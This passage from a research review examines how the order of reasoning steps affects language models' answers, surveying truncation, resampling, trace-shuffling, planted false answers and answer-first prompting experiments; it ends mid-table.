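Many traces had mid-guesses before the boundary, so the models' answers did change during reasoning. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to have the same mid-guesses. The median overlap between two traces, measured as shared guesses divided by all distinct guesses across both, was 0.71. If a model considers much the same candidates each time, researchers studying the effect of order may find little natural variation in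 it across repeated runs.

### Altering numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the 2025 AIME. They picked a random share of the numbers, raised or lowered each by 1 to 5, and forced an answer. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining prefix. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

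| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the steps after the boundary have little or no effect on the answer, and call them epiphenomenal. But altering half of the numbers in those steps changed 28% of the answers. The comparison with the earlier steps is also uneven. When the researchers altered the later text, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to the answer, but when they altered the earlier text, they had removed everything after it, so the model had no intact reasoning to use. Altering the earlier text while keeping the later text would test whether later steps can outweigh earlier ones.

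The 95% figure is consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that models often adopt a wrong result placed after correct working. Cui and colleagues changed the result itself, whereas changing 20% of the numbers at random leaves most later statements of the answer intact.

In another test, the researchers trained a probe to detect when the answer had settled, and cut the reasoning there. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its usual accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens when they cut at the probe's first signal. When they waited for five signals in a row, it kept 98% of its accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens. Most of the text after the answer settles therefore seems unnecessary, although a probe that fires too early can lower accuracy.

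### What the selection rule leaves out

Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the model's forced answer was wrong without reasoning and the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This rule suits a study of where useful reasoning takes effect, but it excludes questions the model can answer without reasoning. As written, it also excludes traces that end in a wrong answer, whether the model's initial answer was right or wrong. The sample would therefore omit cases where the model starts with a wrong answer and argues for it to the end, although this is one of the main ways early reasoning could do harm.

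The rule also makes sharp boundaries more likely, because it includes only traces whose probability rises by at least 0.5 in total. This excludes traces whose probability barely changes, which can't contain a large rise.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answering without this filter in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. For three of their six model set-ups, the table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end of the trace.

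| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, but this average combines very different tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on most of the mathematics problems. A model can often pick the right one of four options without reasoning, but it can rarely guess the right number.

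An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that it was already settled. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded only the most probable option. Further reasoning could raise that option's probability from 30% to 99% without changing the recorded answer.

Many of the changes in answer were brief. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed an average of 7.15 times per trace on the mathematics problems, but only 1.64 times once the researchers ignored changes that didn't last. A single cut can therefore produce an answer that is only temporary.

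### Resampling

Forced answering measures what the model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from where its reasoning is heading. Resampling measures the latter. The experimenter keeps a prefix, lets the model finish the trace many times, and counts how often each answer follows. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, express the probability of an answer a as a sum over all possible continuations c:

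P(a | Q, prefix) = Σ P(c | Q, prefix) × P(a | Q, prefix, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular continuation, and the second is the chance that it then gives answer a. Forced answering leaves out the continuations, so it can't detect a step that mainly affects what the model writes next.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied resampling to sixteen open-weight models, most of them not reasoning models. They sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens and defined commitment as the point after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 80% until the end. The position of this point had a standard deviation of 0.40, where 1 is the full length of the trace. Differences between models contributed 0.16 and differences between tasks 0.07, while variation within the same model and task contributed 0.32. (These figures combine as squares, so they don't add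 up to the total.)

An average boundary position can therefore hide large differences between traces. Each model wrote only one trace per question, so some of the variation comes from differences between questions. Some is sampling noise, since an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of about 12 percentage points when the true probability is 50%.

### Which sentences redirect a trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to measure the importance of individual sentences. They chose 10 mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. These 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place.

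The replacement often meant the same thing as the original, so comparing all the continuations would understate the original's effect. The researchers therefore used only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a language model that measures the similarity of sentences. The counterfactual importance of a sentence S is then

importance(S) = D( answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

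Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when S stays and 40% of the time when a different sentence replaces it. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the replacement lowers accuracy only to 75%, the importance is less than 0.01.

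Sentences that make plans, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had high importance. Calculations had low importance, even though they were the most common type of sentence. With forced answering, however, calculations caused the largest changes. Both results can be right, because a calculation supplies the number the model needs to answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

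In one trace that shows the difference, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model writes, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". It then converts the number to 419,430, gets 19 and eventually works out why 20 was wrong.

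Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, and Bogdan and Macar report that alternatives at that position usually lead to wrong answers. Forced answering doesn't show this change because at that point the model has chosen the right method but hasn't yet done the calculation. The commitment boundary can therefore come well after the step that largely determined the outcome.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) adds that removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can write something similar later. The paper measures a sentence's resilience by how many times researchers have to resample before its content stays out of the trace. If an idea comes back later and the answer stays the same, the idea's original position may not have mattered much. The paper also found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared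 with resampling, which is another reason for caution about experiments with planted errors.

### Whether a fresh start would do as well

Researchers usually limit the length of each continuation when resampling, which can make accuracy rise even when the prefix contains no breakthrough. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens and the limit is 1,000, the model can't finish until the prefix covers the first 2,000. Accuracy then jumps because the remaining work fits within the limit.

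Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by comparing prefixes with fresh attempts. If a prefix has t tokens and the model can write B more, the comparison is

advantage = success rate from the prefix with B more tokens − success rate from scratch with t + B tokens

The study tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, for 178 model-problem combinations. For only one combination, a prefix raised the success rate to at least 75% and at least 50 percentage points above that of a matched fresh start, while a fresh start with 4,096 tokens did not reach 75%. Bulut classed another 84 combinations as unsolved, so they provide little evidence about the value of a good prefix.

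Prefixes saved effort. In 13 cases, the model needed a long prefix to succeed. Nine of these had exactly matched token budgets, and in all nine, continuing from the model's own prefix beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. With up to 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases.

These models usually had more than one path to the correct answer on these problems. This is some evidence against strong path dependence when a question has one correct answer and the model has enough room to find it. This finding may not apply to disputed questions, where different paths can lead to different reasonable conclusions.

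### Verdicts that move during the reasoning

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods from *Thought Anchors* to legal reasoning in a five-day student project. They had Claude write 92 criminal cases and focused on 18 in which a model gave each verdict at least three times in ten runs. When they resampled sentences with a 70-billion-parameter model, the most important sentences usually recalled facts of the case. Planning mattered less than it had in mathematics, perhaps because a judge mostly has to weigh known facts rather than find a method.

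They also made an 8-billion-parameter model give a verdict after every sentence of its reasoning. Its preference moved back and forth, and sometimes changed late in the trace. In one case, police had found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's home, and the model had to decide whether the defendant intended to sell it. The model moved sharply toward "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the drug equipment, then back toward neutral after the next sentence, which gave the defendant's innocent explanation for the scale and bags.

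If a verdict follows the latest piece of evidence this closely, the order of the evidence might matter, especially near the end. But JeaniceK and colleagues didn't reorder the evidence, and their project was small and exploratory.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tracked yes-or-no decisions on a much larger scale. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters predicted whether people earned over $50,000, would commit another crime or would default on a credit card. Each person appeared in two versions that differed only in sex or race and the matching pronouns. The researchers compared the models' decisions with and without thinking, and made them answer after each tenth of the reasoning trace.

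| | Same decision for both versions after thinking | Different decisions after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision without thinking | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different decisions without thinking | 620 | 68 |

Thinking removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508. In the pairs that newly disagreed, one version typically kept its original decision while the other switched. The average gap between their probabilities of "yes" grew from 0.02 without thinking to 0.84 at the end of thinking. Pan and colleagues conclude that thinking strengthens whichever decision a trace is moving toward, whether or not that makes the pair of decisions fairer.

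The growing gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers grouped the pairs by their final decisions, so the pairs with new disagreements would end far apart if the models were confident. Confidence also normally rises towards the end of a trace, because by then the model has written most of its conclusion.

The ratio of created to removed disagreements also needs careful interpretation, because nearly all the pairs agreed to begin with. After thinking, the models made different decisions for 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed and 9.9% of those that had disagreed, so whether a pair initially agreed made little difference. But overall, disagreement rose from 1.7% of pairs to 8.6%, so the models were much more sensitive to the altered detail when they reasoned.

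The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain this increase. A small difference in the prompt led to different reasoning and sometimes to a confident opposite decision, which is a clear case of path dependence. It's less clear how much of the increase is bias against a particular group. In total, the models answered "yes" only for the male or White version in 1,638 of the new disagreements and only for the other version in 1,870. Some settings were much less balanced. For example, QwQ-32B predicted a new crime only for the non-White version in 269 pairs and only for the White version in 82. Making a small, irrelevant change to the wording while keeping sex and race the same would show how many disagreements arise without a change in either.

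### Why a late boundary can have an early cause

A model's opening can strongly influence its answer even if the answer settles much later. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra in half its runs and with a list of cases in the other half. It gets the right answer 90% of the time after the algebraic opening and 30% of the time after the list. In both kinds of run, it must calculate for a while before it can answer, so the commitment boundary comes 60% of the way through. Locating the boundary therefore wouldn't reveal that the opening changes accuracy by 60 percentage points.

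There is some evidence that the very first tokens matter less than this example suggests. Bulut reanalysed attempts at mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using a probe to predict which would succeed. After four tokens, the probe ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one 85% of the time, but mostly by picking out easy problems. When Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, the figure fell to 50%, which is chance, and it stayed near chance through the first 512 tokens. A probe designed for comparisons within a problem did only slightly better on average, at up to 56%.

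This is compatible with the strong link that Liao and colleagues found between first steps and final answers, because their first steps were often much longer than 512 tokens. A model may spend its first few hundred tokens restating the problem before choosing the approach that affects the result. A probe can also miss information, so its failure doesn't prove that the first tokens have no influence.

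Truncation also tests only one order of the material. Suppose a model considers the prosecution's arguments first, then the defence's, and settles on "guilty" 60% of the way through. If it had started with the defence, it might have settled on "innocent", or reached "guilty" at a different point. The forced answers from the original trace can't show which would have happened.

To find out whether order affects the conclusion, an experimenter would have to make the model reason in both orders many times, cutting the traces short to force a verdict after the first side's arguments and again at the end. If the verdicts differ after the first side's arguments but agree by the end, the order affected only the intermediate verdicts. If they still differ at the end, and by more than they differ between repeated runs in the same order, the order affected the conclusion.

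## Experiments that shuffle the steps of finished reasoning

Reordering a finished trace is easier than making a model reason in a different order. Researchers can shuffle the lines, words or tokens of a trace before the model answers from it. Shuffling whole lines adds no false statements, unlike planting an error, and removes no text, unlike truncation.

The model again has to answer at once, so that it can't solve the problem afresh. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems. When OLMo-3.1-32B could write freely, it scored 55.2% with its own trace and 49.0% without it. When it had to start on the program immediately, it scored 55.9% with the trace and 7.6% without it.

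### Lines, words and tokens

Chen and colleagues collected ten traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and tested three models, each on its own traces. The table gives the accuracy of the models' forced answers.

| Text the model read | OLMo-3.1-32B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled across the whole trace | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
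| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random words, as common as in the trace | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| No trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Line order made almost no difference. Two of the models did just as well with every word out of place, which left no argument to follow, so they must have relied on which words and numbers the trace contained. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and can break up numbers, removed most or all of the benefit of having a trace.

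He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, found the same pattern in four other reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On two years of AIME problems and on MATH-500, shuffling sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, while shuffling tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the trace.

Training models to reason doesn't seem to cause this tolerance. Chen and colleagues also tested the version of OLMo that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it scored 78.3% on the AIME problems with the original traces and 78.7% with shuffled lines.

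### Programs are less tolerant

The results for code in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* contradict the paper's claim that shuffling lines lowers performance by less than half a percentage point. The claim appears in the abstract, and the introduction extends it to all three models and all three subjects.

| Test | Lines | OLMo-3.1-32B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | In order | 55.9% | 50.2% | 63.5% |
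| CodeElo | Shuffled | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | In order | 58.1% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Shuffled | 55.6% | 71.2% | 78.8% |

OLMo lost 9.6 points on the programming problems and gpt-oss-120b lost 6.9. Each score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain OLMo's loss and somewhat more likely to explain gpt-oss-120b's. The version of OLMo without instruction training lost 15 points.

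Code probably differs because the order of the lines is part of the answer. An AIME answer is a single number, which can stay intact on one line when the lines are shuffled. If a trace contains a draft program, shuffling puts the program's lines out of order, and the model has to reassemble them as it writes.

### How much of the task is finding the answer

One of the printed traces shows how little a model may have to do when it reads a finished trace. The problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model finds that b must be 21 or 49, which add up to 70. It then checks its work several times, and the answer 70 appears seven times in the trace, on lines such as "Thus answer 70." Shuffling the lines removes none of these statements.

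Cutting traces short gives similar evidence. He, Fan and colleagues kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's traces for the 2024 AIME and forced the model to answer from what remained. It was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time, while the correct answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of the shortened traces. The model seldom did better than it could have by finding a number already in the trace.

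But finding the answer is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues replaced some characters in gpt-oss-120b's AIME traces with black squares, and tested each version with its lines both in order and shuffled.

| What the researchers hid or removed | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| The correct answer, wherever it appeared | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
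| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| The question and all letters | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| The question, all letters and the correct answer | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| All digits | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hiding the correct answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, to about four-fifths of its usual level. In the example, the model would still have 21 + 49 and could do the last addition itself. Shuffling the lines as well lowered accuracy by only two more points. This is better evidence than the main result that line order is unimportant, because the model could not just copy the answer.

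The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because hiding the digits hides both the working and the answer. The second row is better evidence about the working, because only the answer is hidden there.

The table also shows that line order can matter a lot. With the letters hidden and the question removed, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0%, although the correct answer was still visible. The model probably uses whichever clue is available to find the answer. The words "Thus answer" mark it clearly, and the question helps the model recognise what kind of number it needs. Without either, the best remaining clue may be that answers tend to come near the end, and shuffling removes that clue.

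A more direct test would show the model one step at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a procedure that does this, alongside three random shuffles of each response. If the model can produce the answer from one step alone, the order of the other steps probably doesn't matter.

### Correct working with a wrong last line

If models look for a stated answer, a false one should mislead them even when the working before it is correct. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this on correct GSM8K solutions by changing only the final line, "The answer is X", to give a plausible wrong answer.

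| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Gave the wrong answer from the last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

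The three 7-billion-parameter models almost never gave the right answer, while the 32-billion-parameter model almost always did. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some models saw a more forceful version of the false line. Garcia also ignored minus signs that Qwen 2.5-7B wrongly added to many of its answers. Ignoring them affects how often the model counts as following the false line, but its accuracy is zero either way. Three Qwen 2.5 models that read the same version gave the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion, so wording alone doesn't explain the decline with size.

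The smaller models could make some use of the working. With the last line removed, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of problems, compared with 6% from the question alone. When a forceful false line replaced the last line, the model gave the wrong answer 87% of the time. It also followed false lines placed after its own working in 69% of cases. When Garcia corrupted the working but kept the correct last line, the model scored 95%.

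The answer's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer came last, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. In another test, Garcia moved the answer line within the solution. When the answer was correct, accuracy was 94% with the line at the end, 53% with it in the middle and 15% with it near the start.

That last result looks like a large effect of reading order and seems to conflict with the shuffling studies. Repetition may explain the difference. A GSM8K solution has a few lines and states its answer once, so moving that line takes the only statement of the answer out of its usual place. A long reasoning trace may state the answer many times, so a random shuffle will usually leave one statement near the end.

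### Why false answers did no harm in the shuffling study

Chen and colleagues also added false answers to their traces, but these had almost no effect. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy stayed at 91.3%. They conclude that the model doesn't just choose the most frequent answer, and that the numerical relationships in the trace protect it from false answers.

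Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models that Garcia misled, and the effect had nearly vanished by 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also left every correct statement of the answer in place, so their model had to choose between true and false statements, whereas Garcia's models had to choose between a false statement and the working.

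Some false answers were also more believable than others. Garcia used small changes to the correct answer, but 123 was the same for every problem and usually unrelated to the other numbers in the trace. Cui and colleagues likewise found that models resisted large alterations more easily than small ones.

The placement of the false statements probably contributed too. Garcia's false line was the last thing the model read, while a trace with inserted sentences could still end with the correct answer. Shuffling removes that advantage, and accuracy on shuffled traces fell from 90.9% with no false answers to 86.3% with three false answers for every true one. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, but accuracy fell at each increase in the number of false answers.

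The results are therefore compatible, since a large model that has seen several correct statements can ignore an implausible number, while a small model given only one answer tends to repeat it. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could replace every correct answer in a long trace with the same slightly wrong one and repeat the test on models of different sizes.

### Confidence scores barely notice the order

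Some systems sample several traces for a question and keep the one with the highest confidence score, which is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. *Reasoning or Fluency?* examined whether these scores depend on the logic of the trace. Three models with up to about 8 billion parameters each wrote ten traces per question for five sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. The researchers then shuffled the sentences within the traces, calculated the scores from the shuffled versions, and checked whether the selected trace still had the right answer.

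Average accuracy hardly changed, although the paper is inconsistent about the exact figures. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 48.7% to 48.4% according to the text, but from 51.8% to 50.1% according to a table in the same section, and an appendix gives much higher accuracies. In all three versions, shuffling changed each model's average by less than 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy on individual sets of problems changed more. In the table, Qwen3-8B fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, while Phi-3.5-mini rose from 20.9% to 27.4% on a set of law-school admission questions.

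The researchers conclude that the scores mostly measure how fluent each sentence is. This is plausible, but stable accuracy doesn't prove it. The system selects a trace only by how its score ranks among the ten, so it would pick the same trace if shuffling lowered every score equally. In some tests, accuracy was also already too low to fall much. Before shuffling, Phi-3.5-mini's selected answers on GPQA-Diamond were right 21.7% of the time, no better than guessing among four options.

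Accuracy can hide a response to order in the other experiments as well. If shuffling lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 70%, the model will usually still give it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, measure this drop directly:

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the trace's own answer. Correct traces for the same question differ enough in score for the score to be useful in training. When Yu and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for correct traces with high scores, its accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded correctness alone. The model also became more likely to defer to misleading hints and less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Models are therefore sometimes sensitive to order when they read a trace, and this sensitivity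 is not always a flaw.

### Reading a trace and writing one

The main limitation of all these experiments is that they shuffle the steps after the model has chosen all of them. Suppose a model judging a criminal case concludes "guilty" in 80% of its traces when it starts with the prosecution's arguments, and in 40% when it starts with the defence's. Each trace ends by stating its verdict several times. If a researcher shuffles the lines of each trace and forces an answer, the model repeats the verdict stated there, so the rates stay the same. The shuffling has no effect, even though the order in which the model considered the arguments affected its verdicts. Finding that a model's answer doesn't change when the steps of a finished trace are shuffled therefore tells us little about how much order matters while the model is writing the trace.

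He, Fan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the two stages differ. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent operations per run. To do more, it has to write a token and read it back. Some problems need a chain of dependent operations that grows with the length of the input. The researchers prove that for such problems, a model can beat a certain accuracy limit only by using the content of its trace, and that no fixed-depth computation can write that trace, even approximately. But once the trace is complete, the model can produce the answer in a single run.

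Researchers tested small transformers on a task equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible orientations. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that record with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Without any written steps, a four-layer model could follow only about 30 rotations and an eight-layer model about 110.

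Garcia found a similar contrast in ordinary language models. When Qwen 2.5-3B had to answer partway through writing its own solutions, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after a full solution. The model needed the steps to reach an answer, but once a solution stated an answer, the steps had little effect on the model's response.

These findings limit Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models might write reasoning steps in parallel because they can read them in any order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only reading. Parallel writing can't work for every problem. In the rotation task, for example, each orientation depends on the one before it. The task itself requires that sequence, so it isn't evidence of an order effect.

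Shuffling helps narrow down where an order effect could arise. On mathematics problems, large models seem to reach the same answer whichever line of a finished trace comes last. If the order of reasoning changes their answers to such problems, it probably does so by changing which steps they write. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so this may not hold for disputed questions. To test that, one could take a trace containing arguments for both sides, cut it before the first verdict, shuffle the arguments and make the model decide. The model would then have to weigh the arguments itself because it would have no earlier verdict to copy.

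## Experiments that prescribe an order through prompts or training

To learn which steps a model would have written if it had started somewhere else, researchers have to control the order in which it writes, because shuffling a finished trace can't show this. They can ask for an order in the prompt or train the model on examples in that order. With one less common kind of language model, they can also change the software that decides which position in the text to fill in next.

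### Answering before or after the explanation

Most of these experiments have the model give its answer either before or after an explanation. If a model writes from left to right, an explanation that comes after the answer can't affect it. Comparing the two orders therefore shows whether explaining first helps, but not whether it matters which argument comes first in the explanation.

Reasoning before answering helps a great deal in arithmetic. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found that Qwen2.5-7B solved only about 23% of GSM8K problems when it had to give the answer first, which they describe as a relative drop of 67%. The order hardly mattered in fact-checking. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave three models 500 real-world claims with the relevant evidence and asked for a verdict and a justification.

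| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

These figures come from single runs and have standard errors of 1.4 to 2.1 points, so none of the differences is clearly real. The prompt already contained the evidence, so there was little left to work out in the justification. Qwen3-8B also had its thinking mode on, so it could reason before it wrote either part.

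Explaining first can also go with worse results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to grade answers to medical and scientific questions, then trained small models on the grades. Judges that gave a verdict before their critique produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers suggest that a poor critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. But the verdict-first judges also beat judges that wrote no critique in 12 of 16 settings, and anchoring can't explain that advantage, since neither kind wrote a critique before its verdict. The wording of the instructions or chance must therefore account for some of the advantage.

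*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had to choose between statements in an image task. Its error measure was 0.092 when it reasoned first and 0.050 when it answered first. In a test with another model, running out of output space explained little of the error from reasoning first. Of the reason-first outputs, 3.2% ended without an answer, and excluding them lowered the error only from 0.098 to 0.093.

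Which order works better can differ between models on the same task. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked two 7-billion-parameter models whether an image supports or contradicts a sentence. On contradictions, Qwen-VL had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA scored 62.4 when it explained first and 75.6 when it answered first.

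Their test of matching captions to images shows that an average can hide such an effect. When the correct image was the first of two, Qwen-VL was right 71.5% of the time if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the correct image was the second, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. The averages are almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%, but the model leaned toward the first image when it explained first and toward the second when it answered first. Some of this may come from formatting, because explaining first produced more answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

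Instructions about order usually change other things as well. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) asked models in a group discussion to state their evidence before recommending an option. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 55.9% for Llama, but only from 30.3% to 35.9% for Qwen, an increase that could be due to chance. Llama reached 38.5% with a control prompt that asked only for a full, careful reply, so the request for a longer answer may explain part of Llama's gain.

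*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) had no such control. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt instructing it to go through the situation, task, action and result, the model was right in all 20 trials. When the same four steps were placed inside two versions of a commercial prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right in no trials with one version and six with the other. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion first, and describes one response that opened with "Walk" and then correctly noted that the car must be at the car wash.

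The study only weakly supports a claim about order because it has one question and one author, and its prompts differ in much besides order. In the condition that produced no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the conclusion, so the long prompt may have weakened the reasoning itself. A better test would add only "give your conclusion first" to the short prompt.

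### How a diffusion model can answer before it explains

LLaDA, the third model in the fact-checking comparison, is a masked diffusion language model, so it doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, and the software keeps the prediction with the highest probability. The next step starts from the partly filled text.

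Suppose the layout puts the justification before the verdict, and the evidence plainly contradicts the claim. The model may give "False" a probability of 95% in the last blank while many openings for the justification are still about equally likely. The software therefore fills in the verdict first, and the model writes the justification afterward. Devasier found that LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few steps in both layouts, which may be why the layout made so little difference.

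Delaying LLaDA's verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 79.2% when the software withheld the verdict until half of the justification was complete, and to 71.9% when it withheld the verdict until 90% was complete. The model often had the right verdict early and dropped it as errors accumulated in the justification. LLaDA does use what it has written. It was right 97.1% of the time when given human-written justifications, but only 57.3% of the time when given ones it had written to fit a false verdict.

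Yeom, Sok and colleagues got the opposite result on arithmetic in *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026). They turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option questions and withheld the answer until about halfway through. As a control, they withheld one reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | Reasoning token withheld | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
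| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% |

This contrast resembles the one between arithmetic and fact-checking in ordinary models, since arithmetic needs intermediate results and a verdict on supplied evidence may not. LLaDA also had only about 48 tokens for each justification, compared with 280 for each arithmetic solution.

Diffusion models sometimes fill in difficult answers late even when nothing forces them to. Yu, Fu and colleagues prompted LLaDA to put the answer first in its output and tracked when it filled that answer in. It did so after about 10 of 256 steps for a sum of three numbers, and after about 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. But this delay isn't reliable. On MATH-500, with 512 blanks, Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B filled in its answer before most of its reasoning in 73.9% of responses. Restricting it to blanks near the left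 edge of the unfinished text raised accuracy by 8.1 points.

Researchers can change the order while keeping the model and the question the same, because the software controls the order. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared free order with strict left-to-right order. On single attempts, free order was often as good or better. But when LLaDA made 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming test, it solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

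The researchers trace this to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can branch. When the model can write in any order, it tends to skip these uncertain words and return to them once the later text is in place, when only one continuation still fits. Writing order can narrow the range of solutions a model reaches. Controlling that order directly is a cleaner manipulation than asking for it in a prompt, but it changes the order of words, not of whole arguments or cases.

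### Planning from the goal

A planner can work forward from the starting position or backward from the goal. Working backward is easier when few routes lead to the goal, as when a bedroom lies at the end of a long hallway. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, tested both directions with GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. In a third condition, the model swapped the start and the goal, planned forward in the swapped problem, and reversed the resulting plan. The table gives success rates for rearranging stacked blocks and for finding shortest paths through networks, averaged over three network settings of each kind.

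| Task | Forward | Backward | Swapped, then forward | Mix of forward and swapped |
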